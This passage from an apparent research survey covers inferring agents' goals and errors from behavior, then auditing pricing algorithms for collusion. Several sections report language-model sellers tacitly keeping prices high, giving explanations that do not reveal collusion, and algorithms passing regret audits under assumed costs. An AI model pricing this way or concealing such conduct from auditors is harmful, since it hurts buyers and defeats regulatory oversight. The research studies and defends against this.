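Observing the seller against new rivals would not show which explanation is right, because each can be extended to fit whatever the seller does next. That method could distinguish a matcher from an avoider, but there both followed the same known choice rule.

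To test whether favoring simpler explanations helps, Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. Any explanation has to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behavior. An explanation that gives the agent no goal and just specifies its behavior is barely longer than that description, so it is always among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner, as in the last row, also adds almost nothing to an explanation's length.

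They also conjecture that the true explanation of a person is longer than these, because it has to specify every bias, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate and why the effect is weaker for wine. This is less convincing for software, since a seller program that runs a short search over a short profit formula may have a true explanation as short as any other. But the reversed explanation would be about equally short, so simplicity still wouldn't identify the goal.

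The usual reply is to restrict the errors an agent can make. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this reply but argue that the restriction can't come from the observations. They call such restrictions normative assumptions, and they note that people must share many of them, because people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Softmax choice with a positive precision is one example. It makes better actions more likely, which rules out the seller that picks the worst price for its goal. Knowing how an AI agent was trained can support an assumption like this. If a developer rewarded a program for profit and its profits rose, the program is unlikely to be seeking losses and repeatedly failing to make them.

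Another reply is to use evidence other than behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one pair of hidden cards would beat her, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the winning cards. These opposite goals lead to the same move. If Alice were a program, an investigator could read her code to see whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the code's labels were accurate. A neural network has no such labels, so an investigator has to work out what its internal signals represent.

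### Payoff scale and precision

Even under softmax choice, the analyst cannot separate the size of the payoffs from the agent's precision, so a careful agent with little at stake can look the same as a careless one with a lot at stake. The probability of each action depends on precision multiplied by payoff, so doubling every payoff and halving the precision leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, an agent with a precision of 1 that gains 2 by charging 10 instead of 8 will charge 10 on 88% of days, and so will an agent with a precision of 0.5 that gains 4.

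Both agents would also respond identically to any new opponent, so the ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of that kind. It matters when the analyst compares the agent's payoffs with something outside the game. Suppose someone offers each agent a payment of 3 for charging 8, and both value the payment at exactly 3. The first agent now does better by 1 when it charges 8, which it does on 73% of days. The second does worse by 1 when it charges 8, and does so on only 38% of days. The analyst can infer the scale from these responses only because they already knew how much the agents valued the payment.

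In *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) propose a three-step method for estimating payoffs and precision together. They study zero-sum games in which both players have the same precision and payoffs are a weighted sum of known features.

1. Record how often each player uses each action.
2. Use the softmax formula to find the weights multiplied by the precision.
3. Assume a total size for the weights, and divide.

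Size here means the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the second step gives 3 for one feature and 4 for another, so their size is 5. If the true weights have a size of 1, they must be 0.6 and 0.8, and the precision is 5. If they have a size of 10, they are 6 and 8, and the precision is 0.5. Either way, the second feature matters a third more than the first.

Virk and colleagues prove that the answer is unique if the rank condition holds and the players don't use all their actions equally often. Equal use could mean either that nothing is at stake or that their choices are pure noise.

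In simulations with 10,000 observations, the new method's average error in the weights was 0.12. A method given the true precision had an error of 0.14, but its error rose to 0.50 when it was given twice the true precision and to 1.04 when it was given half. These larger errors are almost entirely errors of scale. The true weights had a length of 1, so halving them produces an error of 0.5 and doubling them an error of 1. The new method avoided these errors because Virk and colleagues gave it the correct length.

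An analyst studying a real agent would rarely know this length, which also depends on the units. Measuring profit in cents instead of dollars divides profit's weight by 100. So the method replaces an assumption about precision with one about the size of the payoffs, but this new assumption doesn't affect the ratios between the weights. When Virk and colleagues gave the method lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length, the estimated precision was wrong in proportion, but the ratios stayed accurate.

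### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Softmax choice treats mistakes as random, but many agents make the same mistake every time. GPT-4o, for example, bids about 85% of its value under every auction rule. *Estimating the Preferences of Imperfectly Rational Agents* (Chui, 2023) tested how much such patterns matter by having people recruited online play three-action games. The payoffs depended on a hidden value, which the estimation methods had to recover from the players' choices.

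Assuming either exact equilibrium or its softmax version could give inaccurate estimates of players' payoffs. The estimates improved when the model included players who don't think about their opponent, such as someone who picks the action with the highest possible payoff. Analysts usually treat these players as choosing at random, which discards what their choices reveal about the payoffs. Chui found that modeling these players well improved the estimates more than changing the model of strategic reasoning did.

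### Wrong forecasts

An agent in a game also acts on its forecast of what the others will do, which the analyst usually can't see. Suppose a seller and its rival can each charge 8 or 10, and each charges 10 on 60% of days. If the seller's precision is 1, it could be a matcher that forecasts its rival correctly and gets 2 more from charging the same price as its rival than from charging the other price. It could also be an avoider that gets 2 more from charging the other price and wrongly expects its rival to charge 10 on only 40% of days. By its own forecast, each type earns 0.4 more on average from charging 10 than from charging 8, so it charges 10 on 60% of days.

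Cooperation can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent cooperates in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner that always cooperates. The agent may care about its partner, or it may be selfish and wrongly believe that its partner would punish a single defection by defecting forever. Given that belief, cooperating is a selfish agent's best response if its discount factor is at least 0.5. Because the agent never defects, it never discovers its mistake, and the analyst can't tell from its play which explanation is right. Telling the agent its partner's rule would separate the two explanations, because a selfish agent would then defect.

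Khan, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives*, try to infer these misunderstandings from behavior. In their main example, a blue car wants to move into the lane of a red car. Each misjudges which lane the other is aiming for, so both drive too cautiously and neither makes progress. An observer who assumes that the cars know each other's goals would conclude that both want to stay in their lanes, and would predict their next moves badly.

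In the model, each agent has its own objective and an estimate of every other agent's objective. Each agent works out an equilibrium of the game it believes it is playing, then carries out its part of that equilibrium. The observer searches for the objectives and estimates that best reproduce the agents' combined behavior. Counting the estimates, the observer must infer four objectives instead of two when there are two agents, and 25 instead of five when there are five.

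Khan and colleagues prove that, in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the simpler model's smallest possible error in fitting such data depends on how much the agents' views of the game differ. In their simulations, the fuller model kept working as these differences grew, while the simpler one got much worse.

The fuller model also has weaknesses. The search can stop at a local optimum instead of the best solution. If an agent would act the same way whatever it thought another agent's goal was, its behavior can't be used to infer that estimate. And because the simpler model is a special case of the fuller one, the fuller one always fits at least as well, even when no agent has misjudged another. A better fit to the same data is therefore weak evidence of misjudgment. Khan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated agents that held mistaken estimates, so the tests don't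 show how often it would find misunderstandings that aren't there.

### Asking a model what it believes

If a language model's stated forecast matched the forecast behind its actions, asking for it would remove one unknown. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a way to test whether the two match without knowing the model's goals. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability of a diagnosis. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to choose an action for the same patient.

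If the stated probability includes all the information the model has that is relevant to its decision, its action should reveal nothing more about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives 100 patients the same 30% chance of illness and treats half of them. If the treated patients are ill more often than the others, the model had information that it left out of its answer. The test also checks whether the model shifts consistently toward actions that suit ill patients as the stated probability rises.

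The stated probabilities did not capture all of the models' knowledge, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. This is encouraging for analysts who want to use stated forecasts, although the test involved patients rather than opponents. The test also needs the normative assumption, made by Yamin and colleagues, that the model's payoff depends only on its action and the patient's true condition. If the payoff could also depend on the patient's description, it could reward whatever the model does for each description, and every pattern of behavior would pass.

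Evidence from games is less encouraging. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-action games, a version of poker, and a word game with a hidden impostor. It compared the models' answers about hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, with simple classifiers' predictions from the models' internal activity. The classifiers were more accurate in four of five tasks.

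The models made poor use of this information. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by best responding to the forecast decoded from its own activity than it actually did. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal play, and best responding to its decoded forecast would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

Sobotka and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity directly, pushing it toward a different forecast. In the repeated games, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In the poker game, gpt-oss stayed close to chance. Writing the decoded forecast into the prompt changed the models' choices more, but didn't reliably raise their payoffs. Some of the models' mistakes came from favoring one action's letter label over the other's.

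An analyst who assumed that these models responded well to accurate forecasts would mistake such failures for goals. A bias toward the letter A would look like a preference for whatever outcome action A tends to produce. But the classifiers learned from the correct answers, so they show what information was available inside the model, not what the model relied on. The prompt for the repeated games also asked for only a single letter, and models that reason in writing before they move may use what they know more effectively.

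### Estimating goals and errors together

Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate an agent's goals and its errors from the same choices. Their Preference-Behavior Model scores outcomes with the formula

U = {m × [(1 − s) × X + s × Y] − q × |X − Y| + g × E} / 10

X is what the agent earns, Y is what its partner earns, and E is an environmental result that adds to nobody's earnings. The material weight m is how much earnings matter to the agent, and altruism s is the share of that weight given to the partner's earnings. The inequality weight q is positive if the agent dislikes a gap between X and Y and negative if it likes one. The environmental weight g is how much E matters to the agent.

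The absolute values of m, q and g must add up to 1. This constraint fixes the scale of the weights, which softmax choice leaves undetermined. It is easier to interpret than an assumed length for the weight vector because the weights express only relative priorities. For example, an agent with m = 1/3 and g = 2/3 would give up two tokens for one unit of environmental benefit.

Five more parameters describe how the agent falls short of pursuing these goals perfectly.

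| Parameter | What it describes | What an analyst might otherwise infer |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely choices follow payoffs | That little is at stake |
| Discount factor | How much later rounds count | Indifference to whatever comes later |
| One-step planning | How often the agent looks only at the current round | The same |
| Repetition bias | A tendency to repeat or avoid its last action | A strong liking or dislike for that action's results |
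| Lapse rate | How often it picks an action at random | Weak or inconsistent goals |

A short game shows how an agent's goals can be confused with its planning ability. Suppose each token that an agent contributes returns 0.6 to the agent and gives 0.8 to its partner. The game lasts two rounds, and in the second round the partner copies the agent's first contribution. A selfish agent that plans ahead contributes in the first round, because it loses 0.4 per token but gains 0.8 when the partner copies it, and keeps its tokens in the second. A selfish agent that considers one round at a time never contributes. An agent that values both players' earnings equally contributes in both rounds. Since this agent and the selfish planner both contribute in the first round, an observer needs to see the second round to distinguish them.

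Abels and colleagues look for combinations of goals and errors that make the observed choices likely, starting from a prior belief that agents plan well and make few mistakes. When goals and errors explain a choice equally well, this prior favors goals. The prior is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and giving mistakes a higher prior probability could lead the method to attribute more of the same behavior to errors and less to goals.

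### Three dilemmas and 24 instructed profiles

The experiments used three open-weight models: Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Each played one to five rounds with a scripted partner, choosing a number from 0 to 10 in each round.

- In the *public goods game*, contributing a token costs the contributor but benefits the partner. It helps the environment in some versions and harms it in others, which separates concern for the partner from concern for the environment.
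- In the *collective-risk dilemma*, both players may lose part of what they kept if their combined contributions fall below a threshold. A loss also harms the environment.
- In the *common-pool resource dilemma*, players draw on a shared stock that regrows but can collapse. The more they extract together, the less each unit of effort earns.

The prompt told the model its partner's rule, such as copying the model's last move. This removed most of the uncertainty about what the model expected its partner to do, so the analysis could focus on the model's goals and errors. Each game had 500 scenarios with different stakes and partners, and the models played 100 of them ten times each to show how consistent their choices were.

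Abels and colleagues also wrote 24 profiles to instruct the models what to care about, such as only the environment, or both their own earnings and equality. One profile, for complete indifference, had no target weights, which left 23 to compare with the estimates. In a control condition, the models received no such instructions.

### Questionnaires and games disagree

The same models also completed 15 questionnaire-style tasks, most adapted from research on people. For instance, they chose between ways of splitting tokens with a passive recipient, or between keeping tokens and giving them to an environmental cause. Researchers trust such tasks because people's answers help predict what they do when real money is at stake.

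Without instructions, all three models weighted their own and the other person's earnings about equally in these tasks, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. The weight they placed on the environment was also high in the tasks and much lower in the games, and it was almost zero in the common-pool game.

Poor planning can't fully explain the gap. Abels and colleagues used the questionnaire results to predict choices in the final round of each game, when there was nothing left to plan for. In all nine combinations of model and game, the models earned more for themselves than predicted. Wrong forecasts of their partners' moves are also an unlikely explanation, since the models knew the rules their partners followed.

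The models may weigh the same outcomes differently when the other person is a player rather than a passive recipient, or when several goals compete in one decision. The study doesn't test these explanations. But an auditor who relied on the questionnaires would have expected the models to play much more generously than they did.

Models with near-zero altruism didn't always hurt their partners. In the collective-risk dilemma, a selfish player may contribute to protect its own tokens, which also protects its partner's. In the common-pool game, taking less from the pool can raise both players' earnings. An observer who looked only at the partners' results might have concluded that the models cared about others.

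### How closely the estimates follow the instructions

When the models did have instructions, the estimated weights broadly followed the instructed ones, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the questionnaires. But many of the instructed weights were at the ends of their range, and a method can get a high correlation by telling the extremes apart. The averages below show that the method did worse on intermediate weights.

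| Instruction | Estimate from games | Estimate from questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism of 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism of 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality weight of −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality weight of −1/2 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Material weight of 1/3 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Material weight of 1/2 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Material weight of 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The games barely distinguished a material weight of 1/3 from one of 1/2. The instructions may be part of the reason, because they described the priorities in words, without numbers. A model told to care deeply about its earnings and the environment had a target weight of 1/2 for each. Adding equality to the instruction lowered those targets to 1/3, but the model wasn't told about this change.

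The same instruction could also lead to very different estimates in different games. When the profile told models to care only about the environment, the average estimated environmental weight was 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.88 in the public goods game and 0.42 in the common-pool game. The prompt explained how each choice affected the environment, but in the common-pool game the models may still have miscalculated how the stock would change. They may also have put less weight on the environment than instructed.

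The rules of the common-pool game may add to the problem. When the stock is full, regrowth can replace a moderate amount of extraction, so an agent that cares only about the environment loses nothing by extracting a little, and doing so can make it look as if it values its earnings.

### Predicting new choices

To check whether departures from the instructions were real, Abels and colleagues predicted choices in scenarios they had left out of the estimation. The full model, which estimated both goals and errors, did better than one that fixed the goals at the instructed weights and estimated only the errors. It also did better than one that estimated the goals but assumed nearly perfect play.

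This doesn't prove that the agents' goals differed from their instructions. If an agent makes a systematic mistake that none of the five error parameters describes, the estimated goals can shift to account for it, and so predict the agent's behavior better. For example, a model that consistently underestimates how fast a stock regrows might appear to have an extra concern for the environment.

Transfer between games is a stricter test, because an estimate that depends on the quirks of one game should fail in another. Abels and colleagues estimated each agent's goals and errors from one game and used the estimates unchanged to predict its choices in the others. In most cases, these predictions matched the agent's choice at least as often as those of a benchmark that was given the instructions and assumed nearly perfect play. The collective-risk dilemma was the most useful source of estimates,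 perhaps because it has features of both other games. The estimated weights also agreed across games about as well as they agreed with the instructions, and better than with the questionnaires.

Behavior in one game can be as useful for predicting behavior in another as knowing the agent's instructions, at least compared with a benchmark that allows almost no mistakes. But the analysis carried goals and errors over to the new game together, so a successful prediction supports the combination without showing that the analysis divided them correctly. If it wrongly counted part of an error as a goal, and the agent made the same error in the new game, the prediction would still succeed.

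Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique division. They also used only one description of each game and one wording of each profile, so different phrasing might change the estimates. All three models have about 30 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones. The models played scripted partners whose rules they knew. An agent facing an unknown or adaptive partner would have to forecast that partner's behavior, and the effects of a wrong forecast could then be misattributed to the agent's goals.

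## Telling collusion from high costs in an algorithm's prices

The same high price can come from a seller that competes hard but has high costs, or from one that has low costs and doesn't compete. This makes it hard to separate cost from what economists call conduct, which is whether firms compete or act together to raise prices.

### Conduct or cost

*The Oligopoly Solution Concept Is Identified* (Bresnahan, 1982) shows when market data can distinguish collusion from high costs. Suppose demand is P = 10 − Q, where P is the price and Q is the number of units sold, and firms sell 4 units at a price of 6. Competition pushes the price down to marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, so if the firms compete, their marginal cost must be 6.

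A monopolist also considers that selling one more unit lowers the price of all the others. Its revenue is (10 − Q) × Q, which grows at a rate of 10 − 2Q as it sells more. At 4 units, the price is 6 and that rate is 2, so a monopolist, or a cartel acting as one, would charge 6 if its marginal cost were 2.

A price increase after demand grows doesn't necessarily distinguish collusion from high costs. Suppose demand rises to P = 12 − Q and the price rises to 7. A monopolist with a marginal cost of 2 would charge that price, but so would competing firms whose marginal cost is 2 + Q, because that cost rises from 6 at 4 units to 7 at 5 units.

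Bresnahan's solution is to look for a change in how sensitive buyers are to price, which could come from a change in the price of a substitute. Suppose demand goes from P = 10 − Q to P = 14 − 2Q. Buyers still want 4 units at a price of 6, but a price increase now drives fewer of them away. Competing firms keep charging 6, whether their marginal cost is a constant 6 or rises as 2 + Q. The monopolist's marginal revenue is now 14 − 4Q, which equals its marginal cost of 2 at 3 units, so it raises its price to 8.

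Bresnahan represents conduct by a number, λ. When demand is P = a − bQ, the firms' choices satisfy

P − λ × b × Q = marginal cost

where λ is 0 under perfect competition, 1 for a cartel, and 1/n for n firms that each choose their output independently. The table assumes constant marginal costs.

| Conduct | λ | Cost that explains a price of 6 | Price after demand rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect competition | 0 | 6 | 6 |
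| Two firms choosing output independently | 0.5 | 4 | 7.33 |
| Cartel or monopoly | 1 | 2 | 8 |

The original price gives one equation, 6 − 4λ = cost, with two unknowns, λ and cost. The rotation of the demand curve adds a second equation, provided that whatever caused it did not also change costs.

*Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry* (1987) uses a related test, comparing how well collusive and competitive pricing fit the data under the same assumptions about costs and demand. Collusion fitted the US car market better in 1954 and 1956, and competition fitted it better in 1955, which suggests a temporary price war that year.

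A pricing program that uses a fixed markup could mislead this kind of test. If a monopolist's program always charged three times the monopolist's cost of 2, the price would stay at 6 when demand rotated, and an analyst would mistake the monopolist for a competitive seller with a cost of 6. The tests also need data on the whole market, while a regulator may have the records of only one seller.

### An audit of one seller's records

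*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit for that situation. It treats a seller as non-collusive if each of its prices is close to a best response to the conditions in which it charges that price. A seller can meet this standard whatever its rivals do, and sellers can meet it even if their prices move together for innocent reasons. For example, hotels in a business district may all charge more on weekdays because they know demand is higher then.

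The audit measures departures from this standard by calibrated regret, the gain from replacing each price with its best substitute. Over n rounds,

calibrated regret = (1/n) × max_σ Σₜ [u(σ(pₜ), t) − u(pₜ, t)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, u(p, t) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and σ is a rule that assigns a substitute to every price. For instance, σ might replace every price of 10 with 8 and leave every price of 8 unchanged.

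In every round, the seller has to record the probability with which its algorithm would choose each price, the price it drew, and how much it sold. The auditor must estimate what the seller would have sold at other prices, and can do so without the algorithm's code or the rivals' prices because the seller's prices are drawn at random. Suppose a seller charges 10 with probability 0.1 and sells 20 units each time. The auditor enters demand at that price as 20/0.1 = 200 in the rounds when the seller charged 10 and as zero in all other rounds. The average across all rounds is 20, which matches the seller's demand at that price.

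The audit then has four steps.

1. For each price the seller used, estimate the gain from replacing it with every other price.
2. Take the largest gain for each price and add these gains together.
3. Repeat the calculation for every cost the auditor considers plausible, and keep the lowest total.
4. Add a margin of error and compare the result with a limit.

The third step adapts the rationalizable set of Nekipelov and colleagues by replacing bidders' values with costs, and uses the plausible cost most favorable to the seller.

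The margin of error is large when the seller rarely tries some of its prices. Suppose a seller tries each of five prices at least 1% of the time, and the target for regret is 5% of the highest price. To pass sellers that meet the target and fail those with twice the target regret, each with 95% confidence, the formula of Hartline and colleagues requires about 1.4 billion rounds, or 45 years at one price per second. The formula covers the worst case, so a real audit might need far fewer rounds, but even then it would suit only markets with very frequent sales.

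### Why ordinary regret is too weak

A seller can have low ordinary regret, which compares it only with the best single price, while keeping some of its prices too high.

In an example from the 2024 paper, two sellers have unit costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's value for each product is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and buyers choose whichever product leaves them better off, or neither. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose instead that seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66.

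Seller 1 earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best single price would have earned it about 0.177, so its ordinary regret is slightly negative. Its extra profit from the low-value buyers offsets what it loses by not undercutting seller 2. Calibrated regret is calculated separately for each of the two prices. If seller 1 had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, its profit from the buyers offered 0.66 would have risen from 0.158 to 0.171, averaged over all buyers, so its calibrated regret is positive.

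*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that ordinary regret can fail to reveal high prices even when neither seller has private information. Many algorithms with low ordinary regret almost always choose a price that would have earned close to the highest total payoff if charged in every round so far. The paper constructs a market in which a rival exploits this tendency to steer such an algorithm into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time. Ordinary regret vanishes for both sellers, yet both earn more than they could in any correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which no seller, on learning which price it is about to charge, would gain by switching to another.

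This can't happen if calibrated regret goes to zero for both sellers, because their prices then approach a correlated equilibrium. Bichler and colleagues note that when products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, no seller in a correlated equilibrium can earn more than the margin of a single price step. Prices in the same market can be much higher even when ordinary regret is low.

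One seller's low calibrated regret is not enough to keep prices down, because a rival may still be able to manipulate that seller. But the rival would then have high calibrated regret and fail its own audit.

### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit works only if every allowed price has some chance of being chosen in every round. Many reasonable sellers would not meet this requirement. A shop may charge 2.99 and never 3.00, or a seller may rule out prices it knows would be unprofitable that day.

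Such a seller's records don't show how much it would sell at prices it never charges. In the original pricing game, suppose A's cost is 4, both A and B always charge 8, and A sells 60 units a day. This is A's best response, because it would sell only 20 units at 10. But if A never charges 10, its records would be identical in a market where it could sell 60 units at that price, and there it would be giving up 120 a day in profit. A test based only on these records therefore can't pass A in the first market and fail it in the second.

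The refined audit resolves this by assuming the demand least favorable to the seller. Raising a price never increases sales, so A could have sold at most as much at 10 as it did at 8. The auditor therefore assumes that the seller would have sold as much at an untried price as it did at the nearest lower price it tried. If the seller tried no lower price, the auditor assumes the maximum possible sales. The result is pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest calibrated regret compatible with the data.

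A would therefore fail until it tried charging 10 often enough to show that few people would buy at that price. The shop would not have this problem, because it could have gained at most one cent per unit by charging 3.00 instead of 2.99.

The 2025 paper proves that any test that reliably fails sellers with lasting calibrated regret must be at least this strict. Making sellers responsible for missing evidence on demand is also reasonable, since they can get it by experimenting with their prices. The audit is much more lenient about costs, accepting whichever plausible figure makes the seller look best.

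### Passing the audit with the wrong cost

Hartline and colleagues tested in 2025 whether that generosity could let high prices through. They simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, facing the same kind of buyers as in the example with seller 2's price of 0.66. In each of 100 simulations, the sellers chose among 19 prices from 0.05 to 0.95 for a million rounds. Both sellers used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each price is and usually picks the price with the highest estimate. The researchers gave each algorithm its seller's true cost.

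| | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most profitable equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.159 | 0.114 |
| Where Q-learning usually settled | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.169 | 0.122 |

Seller 1's estimated calibrated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. If the limit is 0.006, seller 1 fails the audit when the auditor knows its cost but passes when the auditor thinks a cost of 0.3 is plausible.

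It passes because its price would maximize profit for a seller with higher costs. When seller 2 charges 0.65, the most profitable allowed price for seller 1 is 0.60 if seller 1's cost is between about 0.21 and 0.31. An honest competitor with a cost of 0.25 would produce the same sales record in the same position.

The simulation compares the estimated regret with the limit without adding the margin of error. These sellers experimented in only 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the formal margin would be above 100, although a seller can't earn more than 1 in a round. Under the full procedure, both sellers would fail for lack of evidence, whatever the auditor assumed about their costs. The simulation is still a valid warning about costs, because the same pattern appears when the researchers calculate regret from the true demand.

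Hartline and colleagues attribute these high prices to errors in the algorithms' estimates of how profitable each price was. The sellers didn't plan to cooperate, and neither could punish the other for a price cut, because this version of Q-learning keeps no record of past prices. An analyst who inferred from the prices that the sellers were designed to collude would be wrong, because the designers gave each seller the goal of maximizing its own profit.

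### Two unknowns and one record

Lomys and Magnolfi inferred costs from prices by assuming that regret vanishes, whereas the audit uses prices and an assumed range of costs to infer regret. A record of prices and sales can support either calculation, but each also needs an assumption that the record doesn't provide.

The pricing game shows the trade-off. Suppose A and B both charge 10 every day. If A's cost is c, it earns (10 − c) × 50. It could have earned (8 − c) × 90 by charging 8, so its regret is 220 − 40c as long as c is at most 5.5.

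| Assumed cost | Regret per day |
|---|---|
| 4 | 60 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 5.5 | 0 |

An analyst who assumes zero regret will conclude that the cost is at least 5.5 and that A is competing, while an auditor who knows that the cost is 4 will conclude that A is giving up 60 a day. The same problem affects the estimated costs of the Swappa sellers. If those sellers had avoided competing with each other, the method would have overestimated their costs and underestimated their markups.

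Changes in demand can help, as in Bresnahan's example, because the same cost has to explain the seller's prices before and after the change. A cost that makes a price of 10 optimal in one month may make it a clear mistake in another. But this works only if the cost stays the same. An auditor who lets costs vary freely from month to month can explain each month's prices with a different cost.

### High prices among language-model sellers

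Many economists use "algorithmic collusion" broadly to mean that learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level without anyone designing them to. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found it among sellers run by GPT-4. Two sellers with similar products set prices for 300 periods. Each saw both sellers' recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next decision. The sellers could communicate only through their prices.

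Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned collusion. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability, while the second said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the equilibrium of the one-period game under both prompts, but they were considerably higher under the first, where total profits came close to those of a monopoly. A separate check found that agents with the first prompt already had the information that lower prices sell more, so a lack of that information didn't cause the price difference.

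Newer models can behave the same way. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues ran the first prompt on GPT-5.2 with a high level of reasoning. The model's average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 in the one-period equilibrium and 1.92 for a monopolist controlling both sellers.

Only some of the language-model sellers that Bichler and colleagues tested kept prices high even when products were identical and the cheaper seller took the whole market. To find out why, the researchers changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. Prices stayed high when the model chose a set of price probabilities instead of a single price. They fell the most when the researchers hid the rival's prices or replaced the detailed price history with a summary. Results varied widely between runs, so the study is better evidence of which features matter than of how much they matter.

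### What the prices show about objectives

The natural explanation for these prices is that the models pursue long-run profit and expect a price cut to start a price war. Keeping prices high can then be a selfish seller's best response, as cooperating can be in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the pricing game with costs of 4, suppose any price cut would lead the rival to charge 8 forever. A seller with a discount factor of 0.5 or more then does at least as well by staying at 10 as by cutting its price.

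Fish and colleagues found some support for this explanation. They reset the simulation to earlier points and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its price by an average of 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. The content of the notes therefore affects prices in the expected direction, but the effects are small, and removing the agent's original notes may have contributed to them.

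The sellers' prices also fit the explanation. Under the first prompt, when the rival's price was 1 lower, the agent's price in the next period tended to be about 0.10 lower, compared with only 0.02 under the second prompt. The agents under the first prompt, who charged higher prices, thus reacted more strongly to price cuts, as they would if they were punishing them. An agent that simply kept its price close to its rival's might produce the same correlation.

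Another experiment fits less well. Fish and colleagues told both sellers that earlier profits are always preferable to later ones. A seller that fears a price war should be more willing to cut its price when the future matters less to it, and human subjects in earlier experiments behaved this way. The models' average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it. With the instruction, the models also expressed concern about price wars more often in their notes. The instruction may have been too vague to make them less patient, or it may have drawn their attention to the future. Or they may have been following a learned habit of avoiding price wars, without weighing future profits.

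The instruction also affected both sellers equally. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) presents a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when one seller is less patient than the other. In the pricing game, a seller with a discount factor of 0.4 would cut its price to 8 no matter how patient its rival was. An auditor could therefore test the explanation by making only one seller less patient, as long as the change takes effect.

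Algorithms can also set high prices without any foresight. Bichler and colleagues tested several standard algorithms, including UCB, which favors prices that have earned well or that it has rarely tried. When two copies of UCB competed, their prices stayed close to the highest allowed. PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that maximizes its total reward over time, moved to competitive prices in five of seven pairings. A seller's price is therefore weak evidence of whether it is planning ahead.

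The models' written reasoning offers more information, but it also depends on the setup. When Bichler and colleagues showed sellers the full price history and the rival's prices, at least 96% of the sellers' notes discussed the rival's behavior. When they provided only summaries and hid the rival's prices, at most 6% did. The two groups differed in the information they could use to form expectations about their rivals, and the prompts had not given them opposing goals.

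An auditor also can't rely on a model's written explanations to reveal collusion. Lee and Park (2026) studied nine language models in *Faithful yet Collusive* and found that high prices and unfaithful explanations don't reliably coincide.

These experiments give good evidence that some language-model sellers avoid competing on price. They don't show that the models value high prices for their own sake, or that they want their rivals to do well. The researchers had set the sellers' costs, so they could tell the prices were too high. An outsider would first have to rule out higher costs as the explanation.

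### Independent evidence on costs

Hartline and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that a seller could pass their audit by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. They argued that regulators already face this problem with human sellers, whose thinking they can't observe either. They aimed to reduce algorithmic collusion to this existing problem, so they accept any outcome that some plausible cost could explain.

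The 2025 paper goes further and recommends investigating costs when the range is wide. It draws on two approaches in US competition law. A per se rule bans a practice without an inquiry into its effects in each case. The rule of reason requires examining the market and the purpose of the practice. Failing the audit could be a per se violation, while deciding which costs are reasonable would fall under the rule of reason.

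In the simulation, this investigation would have to be fairly precise. When estimated regret is plotted against the assumed cost, the curve never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. So if regret falls from 0.012 at a cost of 0.1 to 0.003 at 0.3, it must fall below the limit of 0.006 by a cost of about 0.23. To fail seller 1, the auditor would have to rule out any cost from 0.23 to 0.3, so it would need to know that the cost is less than about 2.3 times its true value of 0.1. Supplier invoices might be enough for a shop that resells goods, but they would be less useful for a software company, where the cost of serving one more customer is hard to define.

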